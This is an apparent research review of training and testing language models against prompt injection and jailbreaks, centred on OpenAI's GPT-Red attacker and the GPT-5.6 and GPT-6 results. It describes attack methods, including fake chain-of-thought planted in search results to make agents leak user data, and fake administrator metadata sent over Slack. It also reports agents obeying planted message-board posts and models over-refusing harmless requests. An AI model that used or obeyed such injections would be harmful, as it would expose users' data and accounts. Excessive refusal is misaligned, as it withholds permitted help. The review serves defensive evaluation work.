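Other studies found a smaller advantage, or one on a different measure. In *MAGIC* (2026), training on fixed, undisguised prompts already produced very strong refusal of harmful requests, but the model too often refused harmless requests that resembled attacks. Training with a live attacker gave a better balance. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' self-play models, with ordinary examples included, answered fewer disguised harmless requests than their fixed-prompt models did. The gap was 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points for the four standard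 models and 8.8 points for the model with its safety training removed. Live attackers therefore have no consistent effect on over-refusal.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reports the most discouraging result for the defender. The defender learned to prefer the good response over the bad one in almost all its recent training examples. Yet late in training, new attacks succeeded against it 57% to 65% of the time, compared with 51% to 67% in a run where the defender was never trained. The attackers in the two runs had learned different things, so the rates aren't a perfect measure of the defenders. The experiment also used only one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run), and another seed might give a different result.

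*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports ablations of the training loop over three seeds, with a live attacker in every version. Training each side for ten steps before switching led to a safer defender than switching after every step. Starting with an attacker that had already trained on single-message attacks also helped. Self-play results, good or bad, may therefore depend on how well the training was tuned.

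### Studies that compare before and after

In IH-Challenge, Guo and colleagues compared GPT-5-Mini with a version trained against their frozen but adaptive attacker. The study included no version trained on fixed prompts. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal test of indirect injections against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. After training, a preference score for the model's style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

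They also hired 127 people to attack both models and revise their attacks as they went, and paid bounties for success. Against the trained model, people succeeded on 11.7% of tasks and 0.4% of attempts, compared with 36.2% and 1.5% against the other model. They didn't give up sooner on the trained model, since they averaged 52 attempts per task against it and 33 against the other. This is strong evidence that a frozen attacker can provide useful training, but it doesn't show how much the attacker's revisions contributed.

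One ablation did change the mix of training tasks. When Guo and colleagues removed the tasks that penalise over-refusal, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for answering permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. The model's helpfulness score on a safety benchmark also fell, from 0.773 to 0.613, so a comparison based only on robustness would have favoured the less useful model.

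Next, they froze the hardened model and trained a new attacker against it by reinforcement learning. The attacker's success rate started low but climbed steadily, so training against a frozen attacker had left weaknesses that a learning attacker could find. They didn't test a self-play defender this way, so it might have been just as vulnerable.

In an earlier study, *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained both sides over several rounds, starting with a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had little safety training. In each round, they trained the attacker on its successful prompts and the target on its own safest and most helpful answers. The share of hostile prompts that drew an unsafe answer fell from 31.4% to 4.8% over four rounds, roughly halving in the first. They stopped there because so few attacks still worked that it was hard to collect enough training data for another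 round.

Ge and colleagues also tried an attacker prompted with examples but never trained. It found the fewest failures and improved the target least of the methods they compared. Like OpenAI's experiment with three attackers, this result supports using a trained attacker but doesn't show that the attacker must keep learning throughout.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) extends self-play to attacks spread over several messages. The trained Qwen defender cut attack success by 68.3% on one benchmark and 52.6% on another, compared with the untrained model. But the test used an untrained attacker instead of the stronger one that self-play had produced, and the comparison included no defender trained on fixed attacks.

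### The effect of the judge

In many of these studies, a language model or classifier judges whether an attack worked, and both attacker and defender learn from its judgments. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), for example, one outside judge scores each response for safety, and the score sets the rewards of both. If the judge misses some kind of harmful answer, training will not correct it, and testing with the same judge will not detect it.

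MART's training looked considerably more effective when judged by the reward model that had also selected the training data than when judged by people. The fall from 31.4% to 4.8%, or about 85%, was measured with that reward model. When Ge and colleagues had people rate the answers, the share of unsafe ones fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, or by a little over half.

The results for self-play also vary between laboratories. Liu and colleagues report that their method reduced the success rate of DAN jailbreaks against Qwen2.5-7B from 39.0% to 22.2%. Paulus and colleagues tested a trained model provided by Liu and colleagues, using GPT-4o as the judge, and found no reduction, with a rate of 36.3% before and after training. The judges differed, and the test settings or model version may have differed too. A discrepancy this large could hide or account for the entire measured difference between a live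 and a fixed attacker.

Liu and colleagues checked for this problem in several ways. They trained with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and found that 8 of 11 safety scores improved further under the original judge. They also used separate judges for tests in which other programs attacked the model adaptively. These checks make it less likely that the improvement over the original model is an illusion. But they don't cover the comparison with fixed prompts, because the published adaptive tests include only the original and self-play models.

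The Python graders in IH-Challenge avoid most of this uncertainty, but only for rules that a program can check. OpenAI's self-play ablations used IH-Challenge tasks, so their scores during training should be more reliable than those of the academic jailbreak studies. However, these scores are less informative about how an agent behaves when reading someone's email.

### From small models to GPT-5.6

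Apart from the model used in MART, the academic models whose sizes are given here have 14 billion parameters or fewer. Their original versions fail often, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. On WildJailbreak, for instance, attacks on the four standard models that Liu and colleagues used succeeded between 67% and 87% of the time before training. A frontier model may have already learned to resist the easy attacks. A learning attacker could then be more valuable, because only it finds the remaining weaknesses, or less valuable, because few remain.

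A little evidence suggests that the method's benefit doesn't shrink as models get larger. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the average relative improvement over the original model grew from 33.4% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 44.7% for the 14-billion-parameter one. However, this is a narrow range of model sizes, and the figures compare self-play with no additional training.

Only OpenAI has results on GPT-5-series models, and it ran its controlled comparison of attackers on a smaller one. It has not described training a second GPT-5.6 on the same tasks with attacks from a different source. GPT-5.6's results on held-out attacks therefore reflect everything that changed between releases, including the use of GPT-Red.

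A more decisive experiment would start with two copies of one strong model. One would train on attacks from a fully trained, frozen GPT-Red, and the other on the same number of attacks from a GPT-Red that kept learning. Human attackers and attackers built from another company's model would then test both copies, and a judge not used in training would score the results. Outside researchers can't run this experiment while OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, though they could run a smaller version with open models.

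## Held-out tests: attacks and settings left out of training

OpenAI hasn't published an ablation of GPT-5.6, but it has tested the model on held-out attacks. A good result means more if those attacks differ from the training attacks in several respects than if they are near-copies.

### Six meanings of "unseen"

Suppose a calendar assistant has trained on GPT-Red's attacks, including many invitations that present a new meeting title as routine tidying. A tester who wants an attack the assistant hasn't seen has at least six options:

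1. New samples from the same attacker. GPT-Red writes another invitation that uses the same trick in different words.
2. Stronger samples from the same attacker. The tester keeps only the invitations that fooled an earlier model most often.
3. A new dataset. The attack appears in a different set of calendar tasks, such as scheduling for a clinic.
4. A new domain. The attack appears in a code repository instead of a calendar.
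5. A new attack family. The attack exploits a weakness that none of the training attacks used.
6. A new author. A person, or a model from another company, writes the attack.

The list runs roughly from weaker evidence to stronger, but an attack can be new in one respect and old in all the others. For example, GPT-Red can use a familiar trick in a code repository, and a new author can reinvent a trick that GPT-Red has often used. A new attack family matters most for testing whether the assistant has learned that tool text has no authority or only recognises certain tricks. A new author helps mainly by being more likely to bring a new family.

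Attacks left out of training can be easier for a model to resist than known ones. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 91% on a set of known prompt injections aimed at web search and developer-supplied tools. It scores higher on some tests made up of attacks it never trained on.

### GPT-Red outside its training environments

OpenAI also ran held-out tests on GPT-Red, because an attacker that worked only in its training environments would be little use against a new product. The main test used a replica of the public competition, whose scenarios and goals differ from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI replaced the human-written attack with a new one written by GPT-Red and ran it on GPT-5.1.

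GPT-5.1 was probably a new target for GPT-Red as well. In a separate test, Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training run against "held-out GPT versions", which included earlier models up to GPT-5.2. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. But these targets were older and less robust than the strongest models GPT-Red had trained against, so they were easier to break than a successor would be.

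According to the GPT-Red announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. The figure for people is hard to reconcile with the competition's records. The benchmark that Dziemian and colleagues built from the results holds at most nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, and 109 of its attacks worked against GPT-5.1. People must therefore have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. The 13% can't be the share of human attempts that worked against GPT-5.1 either, because that share was at most 8.5% for any model in the competition.

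In the paper, Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison as one of average attack success rate. They may have rerun the recorded human attacks on GPT-5.1, including those written for other models, and found that 13% worked. Or the 13% may count only the attacks that participants submitted for judging. Across all models, 8,648 of 67,634 submissions succeeded, which is also about 13%, though that may be a coincidence. Either way, 13% is not the share of scenarios that 464 people broke between them.

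The number of tries matters too. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better with the defender_model tool, and GPT-Red did better still. If each try had an independent 13% chance of working, 13 tries would break 84% of scenarios. Real scenarios vary in difficulty, so it would take more tries than that, but repeated testing could account for a large part of GPT-Red's lead over people. Its lead over GPT-5.5 with the same tool is a fairer measure of its training. Wallace and colleagues don't give a figure for that lead in the text, so readers can't tell how much of the 71-point gap between GPT-Red and people comes from access to the tool and how much from skill.

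People had some of the same advantages. They saw the whole conversation up to the injection point, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could watch the agent's response before submitting an attack. They made about four attempts for every submission.

Their task may have been harder in one respect. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to pass a check, which always required it to hide the attack from the user. Against more robust models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, only 24% to 46% of the attacks that caused the harmful action also passed this check. Wallace and colleagues don't say whether GPT-Red's attacks had to pass such a check.

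A second test used ten held-out data-theft tasks against a Codex agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red worked in an unfamiliar harness that let it choose which task to attack next and apply lessons from one task to another. A frozen GPT-5.5 used the same harness, and each attacker made three runs, starting fresh each time. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red went on to succeed at harder ones and used fewer tokens relative to its progress.

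Both attackers had the same access, so this test isolates the effect of GPT-Red's training better than the comparison with people does. But the test is small, and although its tasks and harness were new to GPT-Red, coding was among the domains it had trained on.

The live test on Andon Labs' vending-machine agent, which talks to customers on Slack, was further from GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red's third goal, besides the price cut and the cancelled order, was to make the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation that closely mirrored the real system and showed the agent's tool calls. It then achieved all three goals on the live agent with a message containing fake metadata that marked the sender as a trusted administrator.

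Wallace and colleagues give Slack messages as an example of a setting GPT-Red had never trained on, so both the setting and the system were new to it. The type of attack was familiar, since impersonating an authority or the user was among the most common strategies in the public competition, appearing in more than 111,000 attempts. The case shows that an attack perfected in simulation can work on another company's live system. How often that would happen is unknown, because this is a single case with no other attacker for comparison. An outsider would also have to build the simulation first.

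### What OpenAI held out of GPT-5.6's training

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on three main sets of indirect injections that it had kept out of training. The first is the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, ranked by how often they worked on a defender model. The second consists of one dataset from each broad domain, such as web search. The third covers the whole domain of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands in a software project.

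Splitting attacks by strength makes a harder test than splitting them at random, but it can put the same trick in both the training and test sets. For example, the one weak wording of the car-brand attack could go into training and the four strong wordings into the test. A model that had learned the trick from the weak wording would then be better able to recognize it in the strong ones.

The coding test changes the setting more thoroughly, because this training included no injections in coding tasks for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had trained on such tasks, so the attacker had training in this setting that GPT-5.6 lacked. But GPT-Red presumably used many of the same tricks in coding as elsewhere, and GPT-5.6 had trained against those.

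By the end of training, GPT-5.6 defended itself successfully more than 50% of the time across these held-out sets, and 89% on the best of them. Wallace and colleagues don't say in the text which set produced which score, so the result for coding alone isn't clear. They warn that grading errors and ambiguous tasks make a perfect score impossible on some tests. In training, GPT-5.6 also had to finish the user's task to earn its reward. If the tests use the same rule, some failures are unfinished tasks rather than successful attacks.

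Even so, robustness rose on attacks that GPT-5.6 never trained on, in a domain where it never trained against injections. This is good evidence that resistance carries over to new settings, but weaker evidence that it carries over to new kinds of attack, because GPT-Red wrote every attack.

### Why one model scores 50%, 96% and 100%

In the replica of the competition, GPT-Red's attack success rate against the same model was below 4%. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack that people had written for the real competition. OpenAI selected and counted the attacks differently in each test, so these results can be consistent with a score not far above 50%.

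In the replica, GPT-Red wrote new attacks against GPT-5.6 and could test its drafts. OpenAI calculates the success rate by dividing the number of successful attacks by the total number of queries to the defender, so every failed draft lowers the rate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the cheaper Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models. The test with the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks contains few weak drafts because OpenAI chose attacks that had worked well on another model.

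The two kinds of score can differ widely even with the same attacker and defender. In a hypothetical test, GPT-Red makes 500 queries across ten scenarios and 20 succeed. The attack success rate is 4%, so the model has resisted 96% of the queries. The tester then reruns the 20 successful attacks. If half of them work again, the model has resisted 50% of that set.

The rate below 4% also can't be compared with the 84% for GPT-5.1, because the 84% is a share of scenarios. But in the replica, GPT-Red's success rate per attempt fell steadily from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6.

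This test is valuable because it is the only one of OpenAI's indirect-injection tests with new authors. The model had a perfect record, since a person inspected the one attack that appeared to succeed and found that the grader had made a mistake. The result is still limited evidence, partly because the attacks were recorded and couldn't change in response to the model.

Participants wrote the attacks in late 2025 against older models, most of which had reasoning switched off, whereas OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 at a high reasoning level. Reasoning alone may help a model resist attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the model Kimi K2, 35% worked with reasoning off and 30% with it on.

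Most of the recorded attacks had beaten only weaker models. Of the 2,679 attacks in the benchmark, 272 were recorded against GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and 44 against Claude Opus 4.5. When Dziemian and colleagues reran all the attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 97.5% of them. If OpenAI used a similar selection of attacks, a model from 2025 would have come close to GPT-5.6's score.

Some of the attacks may not have been new to OpenAI either. Dziemian (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that Gray Swan, which ran the competition, gave AI companies the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones so that the companies could train defences, and held back the rest. OpenAI lists the human attacks among its held-out tests, so GPT-5.6 presumably didn't train on them, but earlier models in the line may have.

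Attackers succeeded more often when they could keep trying. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) relays results from a benchmark that The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes to Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time, only slightly below the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Luna, which did best against GPT-Red, did worst of the three GPT-5.6 models here, at 43.9%. The three had similar scores in OpenAI's test, so their order there may be due to chance. But the small difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that progress against GPT-Red may not carry over to other attackers.

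### The history of fake chain-of-thought

Fake chain-of-thought attacks were a new family that has since become familiar, so they offer some evidence about both new and familiar attacks. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red plants realistic content in a search result, followed by text in the style of the defender's private reasoning. The text cites a nonexistent policy, works out what it requires, and concludes that the model should run a command that sends out the user's data. The defender refers to this reasoning as if it were its own and runs the command.

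OpenAI describes the attack as novel when GPT-Red found it, but people were using the same idea in the 2025 competition. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition's attempts into 27 strategies, and fake chain-of-thought had the highest success rate, at 4.3% of nearly 14,000 attempts. It was among the three most successful strategies against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open-weight models alike. OpenAI doesn't date its discovery, so it isn't clear who found the attack first, or whether GPT-Red can find attack families that people haven't thought of.

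OpenAI measured resistance using attacks from an attacker trained to specialise in this family. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. This is one of the largest improvements in OpenAI's results, but the attacks were new samples of a known family, so it shows that a model can learn to resist a family its developer knows about.

GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on all six of OpenAI's direct-injection benchmarks, but five of them consist of attacks from OpenAI's own attackers. One contains attempts to override the system message, another contains short prompts that exploit ambiguous rules, and a third contains attacks from a run against ten strong defenders. The sixth, TensorTrust, comes from other authors, but its attacks had been public for more than two years when OpenAI released GPT-5.6, and they cover only one narrow task, getting past a password.

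GPT-5.1's score is better evidence of how a model will handle new attack families than GPT-5.6's. GPT-5.1 had substantial robustness training, including training on the instruction hierarchy, but it resisted only about one in twenty of these attacks. Protection against known attacks also carried over poorly to this family in OpenAI's self-play experiments, where fake chain-of-thought still worked on defenders that had learned to resist simpler strategies. GPT-5.6 has trained on a much wider range of attacks and may do better when the next family appears, but these results give no direct reason to expect that.

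### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that fake reasoning works because models identify the speaker mainly by how the text sounds, not by its role label. A model therefore relies on text that sounds like its own reasoning as much as it relies on its own conclusions.

The attack was tested on six OpenAI models, including three sizes of GPT-5. For each of 313 harmful requests, another language model wrote fake reasoning in the target model's style, which was added to the request in a single message. The requests alone succeeded at most 4% of the time, as did standard jailbreaks. With the fake reasoning added, the requests succeeded 17% to 52% of the time against the GPT-5 models and more than 80% of the time against the others.

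They also tried the method on agents summarising a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. On its own, the command worked at most 2% of the time on all but one model. With fake reasoning added, it worked 56% to 70% of the time.

Two ablations helped Ye and colleagues find the cause. In the first, they replaced plausible arguments with absurd ones, such as a rule that allows a drug recipe if the user is wearing a green shirt. The success rate was 60%, compared with 63% for the plausible arguments, so the attack didn't depend on the argument being plausible. In the second, they kept the argument but rewrote it without the phrasing typical of the target's reasoning, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

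The researchers built "role probes" to examine the models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the labels for five different roles, recorded the model's internal activity at each token, and trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity which label was present. Because the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label.

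They then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening. On average, it assigned the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The probability was 83% when they removed all the labels and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as user text. The phrasing evidently had the same internal effect as the label, and outweighed the label when the two conflicted.

The probes also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues ranked 626 attempts by how strongly the injected text registered as reasoning. Attacks in the lowest group succeeded 9% of the time, and those in the highest group 90%. The pattern also held for ordinary injections into agents, which the researchers tested by putting the same command to steal data into 212 templates, some of which simply declared that it came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as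 the command registered more strongly as user text.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It can recognise that the text came from a tool and therefore has no authority, which should protect it from attacks in any wording. Or it can recognise a known pattern, such as a request to upload a file of secrets, which protects it only while attackers keep using that pattern. They conclude that current defences rely on memorised patterns. They also warn that such defences have a drawback, because a model that learns to distrust anything resembling reasoning may start to distrust its own reasoning.

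Their evidence doesn't settle how GPT-5.6 resists prompt injection. They ran the probes on four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and their attacks on the GPT-5 series came before GPT-5.6. In several of OpenAI's published examples, GPT-5.6 reasons that the suspicious text is an injection in a tool's output and decides to ignore it. A model could write this because it understood where the text came from or because it had learned to attach the phrase "prompt injection" to a familiar pattern.

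### Testing a new attack family

The table sets out what was new to GPT-5.6 in each test and what was familiar. All the results come from Wallace and colleagues.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | New | Familiar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of GPT-Red's indirect injections | Stronger samples | Attacker and settings | One of three held-out tests with robustness above 50% and up to 89% |
| Held-out datasets | Tasks | Attacker and domains | As above |
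| Agentic coding | Domain | Attacker | As above |
| Competition replica | Scenarios and samples | Attacker | Under 4% of GPT-Red's queries succeeded |
| Recorded human attacks | Authors and scenarios | Some of the families | Resisted all |
| Fake chain-of-thought benchmark | Samples | Family | Resisted 95.9% |
| TensorTrust | Authors | Public attacks on a known type of task | Improved on GPT-5.1 |

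OpenAI didn't deliberately hold out an attack family in any of these tests. Wallace and colleagues mention holding out "classes of previously successful attacks" in a caption, but the splits they describe are by strength, dataset and domain. The recorded human attacks are probably the closest to a held-out family. GPT-Red may have rarely or never used some of the competition's 27 strategies, such as emotional manipulation, but nobody has published a comparison of its strategies with those in the competition.

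Earlier defences have failed when both the kind of attack and the attacker changed. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) examines defences that had brought the success rate of automated single-message attacks close to 0%. That protection did not carry over when expert human red-teamers attacked over several messages. GPT-Red has had less training on attacks of this kind, so GPT-5.6 may have a similar gap.

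OpenAI could test a new family directly by leaving out one it already knows:

1. Before training, define several attack families by the weakness they exploit, and choose one to leave out.
2. Remove that family from the defender's training attacks, including attacks that combine it with others.
3. Train three copies of the same model: one on the remaining attacks, one on an equal number of attacks from all the families, and one on no GPT-Red attacks.
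4. Test all three copies on the missing family, using attackers that can adapt to each copy and include people and models from other companies.
5. Check that each copy still accepts harmless text that resembles the missing family, such as a document that quotes a model's reasoning.
6. Repeat the experiment with other families left out.

Let r₀ be the share of attacks from the missing family that the copy without GPT-Red attacks resists. Let r₁ be the share for the copy that trained on everything except that family, and r₂ the share for the copy that trained on all of them. The fraction of the benefit that carries over is

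(r₁ − r₀) / (r₂ − r₀)

If the three copies resisted 5%, 60% and 96% of the attacks, the fraction would be (60 − 5)/(96 − 5), or about 0.6. A fraction near 1 would mean that training on the family was hardly necessary, while one near 0 would mean that the developer has to find each family before attackers do.

Removing a family cleanly from the training data would be difficult. Dziemian and colleagues found that attempts in the competition used about four strategies on average, so a strict filter could discard much of the data and a loose one would leave examples of the family in. The result would also depend on how the experimenters defined the families, which is a reason to define them before seeing any scores.

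OpenAI could run a version of this test without training a new model if it kept copies of the defender from self-play. Fake chain-of-thought emerged partway through self-play, so a copy saved just before then would have trained on many attacks but none from that family. OpenAI could test that copy on fake chain-of-thought and compare it with the defender's starting weights. It could also run role probes on GPT-5.6, whose weights only OpenAI has. If the probes classified injected text as tool text however it was phrased, that would suggest GPT-5.6 had learned the difference between data and instructions. If they classified it as the model's own reasoning but GPT-5.6 still refused to act on it, the model would more likely be recognising the attack by its pattern.

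## Safety measurements across released GPT models

OpenAI's system cards include prompt-injection and jailbreak scores for each release, so they can show how resistance changed as red-team models became part of training. However, OpenAI also changed the tests over the same period, dropping some once its models had almost stopped failing them and adding others that use GPT-Red as the attacker.

### Known injections and saturated tests

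The longest series of scores comes from testing models against prompt injections that OpenAI already knew about. The connector test puts these in the output of connected services. A second test covers web search and developer-supplied functions, using stronger attacks in much the same format. Most of the scores below come from OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6. The score for GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model built for quick replies, comes from *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for the versions added to ChatGPT on 6 August.

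| Model | Connectors | Search and function-calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 99.8% | — |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 91.0% |

A test is saturated when models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. The connector test was saturated well before GPT-5.6. After GPT-5.4 the score could rise by only 0.2 percentage points, so it would have been nearly the same whether GPT-5.6 had become ten times more resistant or had not improved at all.

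The largest gain on the connector test came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, when failures fell from 35.1% to 2.9%. This improvement came months before OpenAI finished GPT-Red, and OpenAI's two accounts conflict on whether it trained GPT-5.2 on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. If it did, a small amount of this early training may have been enough for attacks of this kind; otherwise, other training removed more than 90% of the failures.

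The search and function-calling test was slower to saturate. Failures fell from 57.7% for GPT-5.1 to 30.3% for GPT-5.4 and 9.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Resistance didn't simply increase with model size. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 94.6% for resistance, higher than Sol, while Luna scored 89.7%.

OpenAI dropped both tests from the GPT-6 Astra card in September because recent models had saturated them. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed one attack in eleven on the second test, so the claim that models had saturated that test is presumably based on newer ones.

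### GPT-Red as the test attacker

On 3 August 2026, OpenAI added tests against GPT-Red to the GPT-5.6 card. GPT-Red controls one message in each scenario, and failure rates are per query to the defending model. For direct injections, OpenAI reused its instruction-hierarchy tasks with graders made less ambiguous and harder to exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and, according to TechRepublic, 3.77% of indirect ones.

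In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The starting figure matches the August result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that the two models faced the same test. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, so this test is now saturated too, and no later model, including GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2, could improve on Astra by more than about 0.01 percentage points. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna improved substantially over their predecessors on both kinds of attack.

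These scores measure resistance to one attacker, and OpenAI trained both generations of models against that attacker or a similar one. They are good evidence that the training achieved its immediate aim.

OpenAI's best-known figure for GPT-5.6 is harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't name the model it used for comparison. In the GPT-Red announcement, it reports that GPT-5.6 had "6x fewer failures" on its hardest direct-injection benchmark than its best production model from four months earlier. That model was probably GPT-5.4, which was new in early March, four months before GPT-5.6's release on 9 July. GPT-5.5 didn't come out until April.

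The announcement also omits the two failure rates behind the ratio. A sixfold drop could be from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, and attacks on the newer model would succeed 100 times as often in the first case. If the baseline was GPT-5.4, it had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, so the ratio would reflect additional red-team training along with everything else that changed over two releases.

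Each score also applies to a particular version of a model. When OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT in August, the July versions stayed in Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of its system cards, lists two updates for GPT-6 Luna in October, so a September score for that model may not describe the version someone used in November. Astra's scores can't replace tests of GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.2.

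### Low rates over many attempts

An attacker who can keep trying may succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work. The table uses the earlier formula for k independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, with GPT-Red's success rates as p.

| Model and attack type | Rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 20 attempts | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
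| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect | 3.77% | 54% | Almost 100% | About 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect | 0.21% | 4% | 88% | About 330 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct | 0.05% | 1% | 39% | About 1,390 |
| GPT-6 Astra, direct | 0.01% | 0.2% | 10% | About 6,930 |

Real attempts are not independent, and some are more likely to work than others. Suppose that 95% of scenarios are unbreakable and that attempts in the other 5% work about three times in four. The average success rate is still about 3.77%, but 20 attempts at each scenario would break only 5% of them, compared with 54% under the formula, because repeated successes would occur in the same weak scenarios. However, an attacker who knows which scenarios are weak would succeed almost immediately, so the formula greatly understates the risk from that attacker.

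An attacker can also raise the odds of success by learning between attempts. GPT-Red revises its drafts, and OpenAI's rates average its early failures with its later, better attempts. Resending an injection that the model reliably recognises gains an attacker almost nothing. In a real product, repeated failures might also lead the developer to block the account or fix the weakness.

A thousand attempts with an average success rate of 3.77% produce about 38 successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. In this sense, The Decoder is right to warn that a sizable number would get through if attackers made hundreds or thousands of attempts. But the rate comes from GPT-Red working in OpenAI's environments. As TechRepublic points out, it isn't the probability of a breach in production, which also depends on the agent's permissions and whether a person has to approve its actions.

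OpenAI tested repeated attacks more directly on dots, always-on agents powered by Astra that read and act on incoming email. It ran two tests with an internal version of GPT-Red. In the first, the agent received 500 simulated emails in each of 100 runs, and 166 of the emails in each run were attacks. In the second, GPT-Red refined one email at a time using the agent's previous responses and tool calls, making 2,638 valid attempts across 100 chains. No attack succeeded in either test.

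At Astra's rate of 0.21% per attempt, about five or six attacks should have succeeded in the second test. If the attempts were independent, the chance that all of them would fail was only about 0.4%. Dots therefore seem to have done better than expected from the earlier test. The email attacks may have been easier to resist, or the dots' confirmation policy, which sets out when an agent must ask the user before acting, may explain the difference.

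Attempts within a chain aren't independent, so it is safer to base an estimate on the 100 chains than on the number of attempts. If the true success rate were 3% per chain, 100 chains would still produce no successes about one time in 20.

### Instructions on a message board

GPT-5.6 did much worse in another test, which OpenAI lists under alignment. The agent in this test has a browsing task but no internet connection. Its browser cache contains a message board with posts, apparently from other agents, that encourage it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI uses the test to study unintended communication between agents, but the posts are also indirect prompt injections because they are instructions planted in material the agent reads.

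GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts' instructions in 52% of the samples in which it found the board. GPT-6 Sol did so in 11%, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna in none. OpenAI designed the scenario to provoke this behaviour and revised it repeatedly, so the 52% figure doesn't estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would behave this way in ordinary use. If OpenAI based those revisions on GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour, the test may exaggerate Astra's improvement.

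GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than one in 25 queries, yet posts on a message board redirected the same model about half the time. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-Red's includes its failed drafts and the message board is a single scenario that OpenAI had already refined. Even so, the message board result is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-5.6 had learned a general rule that text from third parties has no authority, and GPT-Red's low success rate evidently didn't mean that the remaining weaknesses were hard to find.

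### Jailbreak scores

GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, and OpenAI seems to have used only GPT-Red's prompt injections in training GPT-5.6. The jailbreak scores are consistent with this. In the July card, OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol as comparable to recent predecessors, especially GPT-5.5. OpenAI reached the same conclusion about the August versions, which it tested at their lowest reasoning settings.

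The tests in both cards use attackers that adapt over several messages. When an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI cautions that the results are "directional rather than definitive", partly because one grading mistake can turn a pass into a failure.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests. It used the results to improve the safeguards around the model, but the jailbreak tests in the cards leave those safeguards out.

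The table gives the share of jailbreak prompts that each model refused in the fixed test from the Astra card. Scores rose sharply with GPT-6. "High risk", "severe" and "moderate" are OpenAI's labels.

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
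| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
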